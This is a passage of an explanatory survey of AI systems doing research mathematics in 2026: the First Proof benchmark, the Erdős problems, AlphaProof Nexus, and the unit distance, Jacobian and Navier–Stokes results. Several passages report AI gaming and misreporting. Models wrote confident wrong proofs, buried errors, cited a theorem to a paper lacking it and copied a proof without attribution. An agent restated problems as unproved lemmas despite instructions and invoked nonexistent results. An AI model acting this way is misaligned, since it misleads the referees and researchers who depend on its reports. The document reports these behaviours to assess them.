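Checking a proof with a second, independently written kernel offers some protection. One such kernel, nanoda, did not have the bug behind the Collatz proof. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that OpenAI's adversarial testing with AI later found three more faults, which Lean 4.34.0 fixed. These bugs are a reason to distrust a surprising result that only one version of one kernel has checked. They are a weaker reason to doubt formal proofs in general, because the known exploits took deliberate effort to build and anyone can rerun an old proof on a repaired kernel.

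### First Proof

Most research mathematics still appears in ordinary prose, and only specialists can judge it. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians began an experiment to find out how well AI could write such proofs. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions from their unpublished work. Most were lemmas, which are steps towards a larger theorem, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. The mathematicians published their answers in encrypted form and released the key about a week later, because they wanted to test whether AI could solve the problems without finding the solutions in the literature. A correct proof can take many forms, so an expert had to read each attempt.

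In the team's own trials, publicly available models wrote confident proofs of all ten lemmas, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of the two already existed, according to *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026). A sketch of the answer to another problem was in an archived copy of its author's website, but the models still failed to complete it.

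AI companies did better with models that the public could not use. OpenAI's chief scientist first announced that six of its ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. A week later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company reduced this to five and conceded that its proof of the second problem was wrong. Its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to clarify some proofs after hearing from experts, and chosen the best of several attempts at some problems.

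Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia seemed to get six problems right, though experts disagreed about one. Google said nobody had intervened. Together the two companies solved as many as eight problems, at least partially, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Teams using public models, including some that had several models check each other's work, reached three.

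The experiment also showed how hard it was to judge the proofs. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with the correct proofs. The models overstated published results or buried crucial mistakes in tedious calculations. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that nobody who understood the words would make such errors. A referee who relies on the usual signs of competence can therefore miss them.

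### The graded rounds

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves, with no human input and a limit of 24 hours. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses. A harness is software that calls one or more models many times, for example to try different approaches and check the results. Thirty specialists refereed the proofs, two or three to each proof. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names, so the referees did not know which system had written each proof.

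The editors gave each proof one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. In doubtful cases, a revision was minor if the referees would trust a competent mathematician to repair the error without seeing the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however badly written. The referees still debated whether one proof with a major gap deserved rejection or a chance of repair.

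At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The third problem shows why people had to do the grading. Several weights add up to 1, and each is kept, independently, with probability *p*. The task is to find the values of *p* for which, whatever the weights, the total weight kept is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. With two weights of ½ and *p* = 0.6, both must be kept for the total to reach 0.6. The probability of that is 0.36, so 0.6 is not one of these values.

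The mathematicians who set the problem had proved the inequality only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that extending this to 1/3 might be as hard as a conjecture that had been open for almost forty years. A harness called ProofCouncil showed that the inequality can fail for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved it for *p* = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as well as for another family of fractions. It missed the link to the old conjecture. The referees judged the mathematics correct and new, and asked for minor revisions. Two other systems tried to prove the inequality for all *p* up to 1/3, but they relied on results that do not appear in the papers they cited, and the referees rejected both. Checking the proofs in Lean could have exposed the missing steps, but it could not have settled how much credit a partial answer to an open-ended question deserves.

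A proof checker would catch only some of the other failures. On the fourth problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that matched what it had to prove, attributed it to a paper that does not contain it, and deduced the answer in a line. A proof checker would have caught this, because an unproved theorem counts as an extra axiom. On the second problem, ProofCouncil's proof followed a published paper by the problem's author without citing it, in places line by line and with the same labels. The organisers wrote that they would have flagged a human submission like this for plagiarism. A proof checker would have accepted the proof, since the mathematics was correct.

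The third round, in October, allowed human proofs of up to twelve pages. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a proof needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. A blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness, so a system with no proof did better to leave the answer blank than to submit a wrong proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, observes that this scoring makes the burden of reading wrong proofs part of the test. Anthropic's system Siege declined five problems and solved three of the other five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

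The table shows how many of the ten problems each system solved in the two graded rounds.

| System | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 (one run failed for technical reasons) | 9 |
| OpenAI model without a harness | 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | – |
| Princeton Momus | 1 | – |
| MerLean | – | 4 |
| Siege | – | 3 |
| Humanize | – | 0 |

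The problems and the scoring both changed between rounds, so scores in the two columns cannot be compared directly. ProofCouncil did better than the bare OpenAI model in each round, but First Proof (2026) reported that it cost $1,888 in October, compared with $36 for the OpenAI model. Humanize was the only entrant built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, and all of its proofs contained major errors. Three problems went unsolved in June, whereas every problem in October was solved by at least one system.

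How far these scores apply to ordinary research depends on how the organisers chose the problems. Each problem had a known and fairly short proof, which makes it easier than a typical open problem, where nobody knows whether a short proof exists. But the June organisers tried candidate problems on several leading models, with a thirty-minute limit, and kept ten that none of them solved, which made the set harder than a random sample of lemmas. The organisers stressed that no round required a machine to choose a question or develop a new theory.

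### Correct but hard to read

June's referees also found that correctness and clarity did not go together. Three referees agreed that ChatGPT's proof for the sixth problem was correct and complete, but one described it as having "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Another called the UCLA system's proof of the same result "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Systems explained trivial algebra at length, hurried through the hardest steps, and left out the diagrams that mathematicians depend on in geometry and topology. ChatGPT's attempt at the eighth problem, by contrast, was generally clear but skipped the crucial step. Abouzaid had made a similar observation in February, saying that the correct AI proofs had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics".

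Formal proofs can be much harder to read. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The Lean proof is reportedly about 17 million lines long, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to read it.

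Alpöge released a short explanatory note with the Lean files instead of a conventional paper. This partly meets Riehl's standard of pairing a formal proof with one in ordinary language. First Proof scores exposition separately, which gives developers some reason to improve their systems' writing, but progress has been slow. In October, ProofCouncil solved nine problems, but about a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition. Citation is improving faster. The referees found adequate references in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers, but in seven of the answers from ProofCouncil, which used Astra as a base model.

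Explaining a machine's proof in prose can introduce errors. In January 2026 an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof that settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) rewrote the proof as ordinary mathematics because the formal version "may not be readily digestible". ChatGPT wrote much of the text, and the author warned that it might contain mistakes. Lean had checked only the original proof, so a reader who doubts a step in the explanation has to go back to the code.

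## The Erdős problems as a public record

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers, letters and lectures, and offered cash prizes for answers to some of them. Most are in number theory, which studies whole numbers, or in combinatorics and graph theory, which study ways of arranging, counting and connecting objects. Some are minor curiosities, but specialists have worked on others for decades.

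Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős's questions in early 2023 because he had trouble tracking which ones people had solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he meant the list for his own use and put it on a website for convenience. Where Erdős had been vague, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the question. By August 2026 his database held 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, and AI companies were using it as an informal benchmark.

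### What "open" means

When Bloom labels a problem "open", he means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). A solution may exist in a paper he has never seen, perhaps one that does not mention Erdős. For example, Google's Gemini model found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089 without the paper's author realising.

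Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public page that lists AI contributions to the Erdős problems. He calls the label "open" provisional, because nobody has searched the literature thoroughly for many of the problems. He also warns against comparing raw counts. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports that the hardest problems are "several orders of magnitude" harder than the easiest, and that mathematicians have never seriously attempted many of the easy ones. A problem may therefore have stayed open for fifty years because many experts failed to solve it or because nobody looked at it.

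Even before the AI searches, a change from "open" to "solved" did not always record a new proof. Bloom made 111 such changes between the start of 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month, and some of them recorded that someone had rediscovered or verified an old proof.

### The literature searches of October 2025

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician then at Columbia University, was browsing the database when he came to problem 339, which seemed to him too easy to still be unsolved. He asked ChatGPT, which found a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

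Sellke announced, accurately, that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had only found papers that he did not know about. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Weil later deleted the post.

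Checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake, because the published proofs were presumably correct. Novelty has to be checked separately, and that check is less conclusive. One old paper can show that a result is not new, but an unsuccessful search only makes novelty more likely. How much more likely depends on how well the searchers know the field. Contamination is another difficulty, since a language model's apparent discovery may be partly recall.

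The same mistake soon happened again, this time with a proof that a model had written. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and wrote that he believed it was the first fully autonomous solution by a language model. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

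### The first new proofs

Barreto and Price succeeded with problem 728, a question about divisibility. GPT-5.2 Pro found an argument by 4 January 2026, and Barreto used Aristotle to turn it into the Lean proof described earlier. The statement in the database was vague, and at first nobody was sure that the proof answered the question Erdős intended. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, the user KoishiChan, who had often traced supposed AI solutions to earlier papers, could not do so this time.

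The two friends supplied no mathematical ideas, but they had noticed that the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. Price later began routinely passing each solution to a fresh chatbot for criticism until one seemed correct. He says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the results, and he relies on Barreto to find mathematicians who can. Problem 728 was minor and was solved with known methods. In May, Barreto and Price published a more significant result, a solution to problem 1196, with Tao and other mathematicians.

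Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column between October and mid-February. That was roughly 25 a month, several times the earlier rate. Most of the help was still literature search, but in at least two cases a model had produced an original, valid proof with little human input.

A Google DeepMind team found a similar mixture when it ran Gemini on 700 problems that the database listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* reports five apparently new solutions and eight old ones found in the literature, whereas Quanta Magazine gives four and nine. Both counts total thirteen, so someone may have found an earlier solution to one of the problems in the meantime. By either count, most of the thirteen problems had already been solved, so Gemini did not prove thirteen open problems.

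### Counting contributions

Tao's page sorts AI contributions by type. The table gives the number of problems in the six largest categories, as *From Solvers to Research* counted them from the page's final data of 30 June 2026. A problem can appear in more than one row.

| Contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| Formalizing a proof or result | 184 |
| Collaboration between people and AI | 116 |
| Searching the literature | 77 |
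| Mainly AI, with no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| Mainly AI, building on earlier work known at the start | 37 |
| Mainly AI, with comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |

The fourth and sixth rows give a rough idea of how often people later find comparable work for a result that seemed new. If no problem is in both rows, this happened for 24 of 81 problems, or about 30%. Further searches could move more problems out of the fourth row. Some entries are also partial, incorrect or unverified results, so the fourth row's total of 57 is not a count of complete solutions.

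Public entries like these are good evidence of which kinds of work AI could do and when. In October 2025 models were mainly finding proofs that people had written, and three months later they were producing new ones for neglected problems. The totals are weaker evidence of how fast the models improved, because more people began trying after the first successes, and the comment function that Bloom added in August 2025 had already brought together a community. Mathematicians' own efforts also changed. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them because AI leaves "no point anymore". Later figures therefore cannot show how AI compares with mathematicians working at full strength.

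There is also no list of failures, so nobody knows how many problems people gave to a chatbot before giving up. Fifty-seven results from a hundred attempts would indicate a very different ability from fifty-seven out of ten thousand. Bloom also complains that people with little mathematical training post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read.

The Erdős problems also make AI look better at mathematics than problems from most other fields would, because they are concentrated in number theory and combinatorics, where language models have done better. Yet they supply a large share of the evidence. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI work on open problems, selected 50 results for a closer look, of which 14 were explicitly related to Erdős.

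### AlphaProof Nexus

A separate Google DeepMind team did publish the number of problems it attempted. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system for building agents that search for Lean proofs. An agent starts with a file containing the formal statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Several copies of Gemini edit the file, run Lean, read its error messages and try again. They can pass smaller gaps in the proof to AlphaProof, an earlier system trained on olympiad-level problems, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure.

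Lean accepts or rejects a proof but does not measure how close a failed attempt came. In the most elaborate agent, a cheaper model therefore compares unfinished attempts and ranks them the way chess players are ranked. Later attempts start from the more promising ones.

The team ran this agent on all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then available in a public collection, with a limit of 3,000 rounds of work per problem. The agent solved nine, or 2.5%, and experts on the team confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original questions. The nine belong to seven numbered entries in Bloom's database, since the agent solved two parts each of problems 12 and 741. Two of the nine are variants of their entries' main questions, and someone other than Erdős posed one of these variants.

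Problem 125, from 1996, illustrates the kind of mathematics involved. One list contains the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on), and another contains the numbers that do so in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). The question is whether the sums of one number from each list make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to *N*, however large *N* becomes. Counting the available pairs does not settle this, because their number grows faster than *N*.

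The agent proved that the answer is no, using the fact that powers of 3 and powers of 4 sometimes nearly coincide. For instance, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. The largest number below 243 in the first list is 121, and the largest below 256 in the second is 85. These add up to 206, and the next possible sum is 243, so none of the numbers from 207 to 242 is a sum. The proof repeatedly uses such near-coincidences to thin out the sums until the share falls as low as one likes.

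The work also improved the database. The original wording of problem 125 and of the first part of problem 741 referred only to "density", which can mean several things. After the agent found proofs under one reading, the wording was made more precise, and the agent solved the corrected versions too.

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars for each solved problem, but note that this excludes the cost of finding which problems were tractable. If the agent had spent only $300 on each problem, the full search would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* fixed its 68 problems and a $300 budget in advance, and the best model tested had a similar success rate, solving 2 of the 68.

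In a sample of the failures, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when its instructions forbade this. In other cases it relied on supposedly established results that did not exist. Lean rejected all of these attempts.

A much simpler agent, which just kept writing and checking proofs, later solved the same nine problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. The team tried it only on problems the elaborate agent had already solved, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 353 it would have solved by itself. Its success still suggests that much of the ability came from the underlying model, especially since versions using smaller models solved none of the nine.

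### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because a typical point has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

A grid gives more pairs if a longer distance counts as the unit. In a grid of whole-number points, a typical point has twelve others at distance 5. Four lie along the grid lines, and the other eight are 3 units away in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1, so a large grid has almost 6*n* pairs. Larger grids allow distances that occur in more directions, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of *n*.

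Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For every exponent greater than 1, even 1.0001, he expected the largest possible number of pairs to be below *n* raised to that exponent once *n* is big enough. Mathematicians had proved this only for exponents above 4/3, a result from 1984. In 1982 Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and by 1995 he had raised the prize to $500.

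On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The conjecture is about growth, so no single arrangement could refute it. The model constructed arrangements for infinitely many values of *n* and showed that the number of pairs in each is at least *n* raised to a fixed exponent greater than 1.

Erdős's grid can be treated as a number system, the Gaussian integers, which have the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced this with a sequence of larger number systems. In the simplified proof by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, each element of such a system has *f* coordinates, and each coordinate is a point in the plane. The construction then goes as follows:

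1. Find many special elements, all of whose coordinates are at distance 1 from zero.
2. Collect the elements of the system that lie in a bounded region. Adding a special element to one of them moves every coordinate by exactly 1.
3. Keep only one coordinate of each collected element. This produces a set of points in the plane, in which every such move between two collected elements gives a pair at distance 1.

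The proof shows there are at most about *a*ᶠ points and at least about *b*ᶠ pairs, where *b* is larger than *a* and neither changes as *f* grows. The number of pairs is then at least the number of points raised to the power log *b* / log *a*, which is greater than 1. If *a* were 100 and *b* were 110, for example, the exponent would be about 1.02. The hard part is finding number systems with enough special elements. The model did this using infinite towers of number systems that algebraic number theorists had studied for other purposes.

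The model's own proof did not give a value for the exponent. In the simplified version, the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture but has no visible effect on any arrangement a person could draw. The extra factor reaches 2 only when the number of points has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

### How mathematicians checked and judged it

People checked this proof by reading it. OpenAI staff asked Daniel Litt to look at it because he knew the number theory involved, and he wrote that he was soon convinced. He was one of the nine mathematicians behind the simplified proof, which is only a few pages long. Another of the nine, Victor Wang, thought the proof had been easier to check because it was short, since people might have been less willing to work through a longer argument.

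OpenAI described the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had tried on a collection of Erdős problems. The proof came from a single attempt, although people then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to improve the writing. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, cautioned that the public had heard much less about the many other problems the model failed to solve. The result shows that the model could solve a famous problem, but not how often it solves such problems.

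There is better evidence that the unit distance problem was hard. On 16 April, before its solution appeared, Bloom included it in a published list of his top ten Erdős problems, so hindsight cannot have influenced his choice. He made the list partly to answer people who had concluded from the early AI solutions that all the Erdős problems were trivial. Alon thought it fair to say that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had considered the unit distance problem.

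The nine disagreed about how hard the solution was to find. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof, but she added that nobody would have had a reason to assemble them. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems but made no progress. He had thought of letting the systems grow, as the model did, but found the idea intimidating and knew that it often fails.

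Will Sawin explained why the right approach is easy to miss. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number system and take more and more points from it. Every choice of system gives Erdős's original bound, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. The improvement appears only when the system grows while the region from which the points are taken stays the same size.

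Timothy Gowers proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the list of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and the second would be to generalize Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, to use number systems of increasing size while keeping the relevant primes small. Gowers guessed that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than for the best human work on a related problem about distances. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he thought proving it would have required a major new idea. Still, he wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation".

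These judgements are compatible. The ideas were mostly available, but few people knew both the geometry and the number theory, and hardly any of them doubted the conjecture. The model had an advantage partly because of its breadth and partly because it pursued an unpopular possibility. Arul Shankar read its reasoning and found that most of it was spent trying to build a counterexample. Wood did criticise the citations for omitting closely related earlier work. A human author might have left that work out because they didn't know about it, but the model had in some sense read it.

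### What people built on it

Sawin simplified the model's proof by using a single well-chosen prime where the model had used many. His *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), which appeared the same month, raised the exponent to 1.014. With that exponent, the extra factor reaches 2 at about 3 × 10²¹ points. Aaronson reported that by 27 May somebody had claimed an exponent of about 1.034. The true exponent could still be anything up to 4/3.

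Sawin found serious obstacles to extending the method to the three-dimensional version of the problem and to the question of how few different distances *n* points can have. Bloom thought the counterexample had taught geometers something about the reach of number theory, but noted that it provided none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

It did help with another of Erdős's conjectures, on sums and products. Adding pairs of whole numbers from 1 to *n* gives only 2*n* − 1 different sums, but multiplying them gives many more different products. The first *n* powers of 2 have few different products and many different sums. In the 1970s Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that every set of *n* numbers must have *n*² different sums or *n*² different products, to within a factor that grows more slowly than any power of *n*. Within days of OpenAI's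 announcement, four mathematicians, including Bloom and Sawin, used related techniques to construct sets of real numbers for which both counts are too small. They did almost all of this work themselves. The conjecture is still open for sets of whole numbers.

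## Two announced solutions: the Jacobian conjecture and Navier–Stokes

Checking OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture required specialists in number theory. In July 2026 a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared, and anyone can check it with a little calculus and arithmetic. In September OpenAI released a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Checking could show whether each result was correct, but not how much of the work the machines had done by themselves.

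### The Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic and Harvard University, posted three polynomials on the social media platform X that disproved the Jacobian conjecture. He had found them with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) describes the conjecture as open since 1939. An 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus already contains the exact statement, according to *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over $\mathbb{C}^n$ and its Complete Resolution* (2026).

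The conjecture concerns polynomial maps. A polynomial is an expression built from variables and fixed numbers by addition, subtraction and multiplication. A polynomial map uses polynomials to calculate the coordinates of one point from those of another. For example, one such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²). It has a polynomial inverse, which undoes it by sending (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²).

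The Jacobian determinant, calculated from the derivatives of the polynomials, measures how much a map magnifies volume near each point. A negative determinant means the map also produces a mirror image. If the determinant at a point is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so it is invertible near that point. The conjecture was that a polynomial map with the same nonzero determinant everywhere must have a polynomial inverse. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao describes this as the claim that a polynomial map invertible near every point is invertible as a whole.

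Alpöge's map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

To see that the map has no inverse, start with the point (0, 0, −1/4). Every term containing *x* or *y* vanishes, so the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). Now take (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2, and the three coordinates are:

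- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The two points and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so someone who knows only that result cannot tell which of the three points it came from.

The determinant takes more work. Where *x* and *y* are both zero, the nine derivatives form the rows (0, 0, 1), (3*z*, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), whose determinant is −2 for every *z*. Elsewhere the derivatives are longer, but when they are multiplied out everything cancels except −2. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* has a short check for the commercial program Mathematica. The same check in Python, with the free algebra package SymPy, takes five lines and should print −2:

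```
from sympy import *
x, y, z = symbols('x y z')
u, v = 1 + x*y, 4 + 3*x*y
F = Matrix([u**3*z + y**2*u*v, y + 3*x*u**2*z + 3*x*y**2*v, 2*x - 3*x**2*y - x**3*z])
print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))
```

The map can separate nearby points everywhere and still send three points to one place because it sends some very distant points close to where it sends the origin. For instance, it sends (100, 0, 0.0002) to (0.0002, 0.06, 0), only 0.06 from where it sends (0, 0, 0). If distant points always went to distant places, a map with this determinant would have to be invertible.

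### Why the counterexample convinced people at once

Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same result, so nobody had to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that others checked the map in Lean the same day, and it adds a verification in Isabelle, a different proof assistant. The conjecture is also short and precise, which leaves little room for formalizing it incorrectly.

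Claude was unlikely to have recalled a published answer, because the conjecture is so famous that a counterexample would have been news whenever it appeared. The mathematician Arno van den Essen, who wrote a monograph on the conjecture in 2000, responded to the announcement with *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

Other mathematicians built on the map within days. Gao reports that someone published an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and that David Speyer gave a geometric explanation on 23 July. In that explanation, the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Several tangents to one curve can pass through the same point, which is why different inputs can give the same output. An earlier explanation, posted a day after the announcement, also came from AI, according to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*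 (2026). Gao, with Claude's help, constructed counterexamples in every dimension above two. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions (*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

None of this shows whether Claude found the map after a single request or after weeks of guidance, since the polynomials would be the same either way. Ramos and colleagues say that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map.

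### Making a fluid blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. They treat a fluid as a continuous substance and ignore its molecules. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* + ∇*p* = *ν*Δ*u* + *f*  and  ∇ · *u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (internal friction), and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity. The term (*u* · ∇)*u* describes how the fluid carries its own motion, which can sharpen differences in speed. The viscosity term smooths them out. The second equation means that fluid never piles up or thins out anywhere.

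The prize question is whether the smoothing is always strong enough to keep a flow smooth. If it isn't, a flow that starts smoothly could reach unlimited speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup or a singularity. A real fluid cannot do this, so the equations would stop describing a real fluid at a singularity. Under the official statement of the problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, a solver can either prove that flows without an outside force always stay smooth or find a flow that breaks down. In the second case the solver may add a smooth outside force, meaning one with no jumps or kinks in the force itself or in any of its rates of change.

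According to Howlett, in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts left out the force when stating the problem because they assumed it made no difference to blowup. But including a force lets a mathematician choose the flow first and then calculate the force it needs, so the equations hold automatically. The difficulty is choosing a flow that blows up while the force stays smooth.

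A much simpler equation illustrates this. Suppose a speed *v* changes at the rate *v*² + *f*, where *f* is the force. The speed *v* = 1/(1 − *t*) becomes infinite at time 1, and its rate of change is exactly *v*², so it needs no force. If the rate were −*v* + *f* instead, the same speed would need a force that also becomes infinite, so the singularity would come from the chosen force. For Navier–Stokes, the terms on the left and the viscosity term have to become enormous but almost cancel.

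Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed this strategy over several years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they stacked infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow with a smooth force. The combined flow blew up, but the combined force was no longer smooth. By 2023 they had proved blowup with such a rough force for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

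Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up their approach with Alpöge about a year before the September announcements. The two used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can blow up with a smooth force, and by 22 August they had verified the proof in Lean. Buckmaster called the first version Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". They had planned to spend longer on a readable account but published late on 7 September because they learned that word of their progress had reached OpenAI. That night, Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup* reported Tao's opinion that in principle their method did not seem far from Navier–Stokes.

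### OpenAI's solution

OpenAI announced the next morning that an internal model had crossed that gap. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work went as follows:

1. On 1 September staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They launched agents at all the problems still open, and at some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, they suggested the versions that ask for a proof of smoothness to some groups and the versions that ask for a breakdown to others.
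2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force.
3. Staff moved agents from the other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model.
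5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

The solution is a spinning column of fluid that gets narrower, shorter and faster. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes it in terms of *τ*, the time left before the singularity. The radius shrinks like *τ*^(1/2) and the height like *τ*^(1/2 − *h*), where *h* is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The speed grows like *τ*^(−1/2 − *h*). When the remaining time falls by a factor of a million, the radius falls by a factor of 1,000 and the speed rises by a little more than 1,000. The column's kinetic energy still falls by a factor of more than 600, because the column contains so much less fluid.

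The column nearly satisfies the equations without an added force, but it has to join the calmer fluid around it. In the ring where they meet, the force needed to keep the flow going would become infinite. The proof therefore adds rapid ripples in this ring. A very small force starts each ripple, and the rotation and stretching of the surrounding fluid make it grow. The ripples' velocity points inward and outward equally often, so it averages to zero, but the ripples still carry momentum. Fluid that moves outward while turning faster than average and fluid that moves inward while turning slower both shift rotation outward. With suitably chosen ripples, this transfer replaces the infinite force. After many smaller corrections, the remaining force is smooth right up to the moment of blowup.

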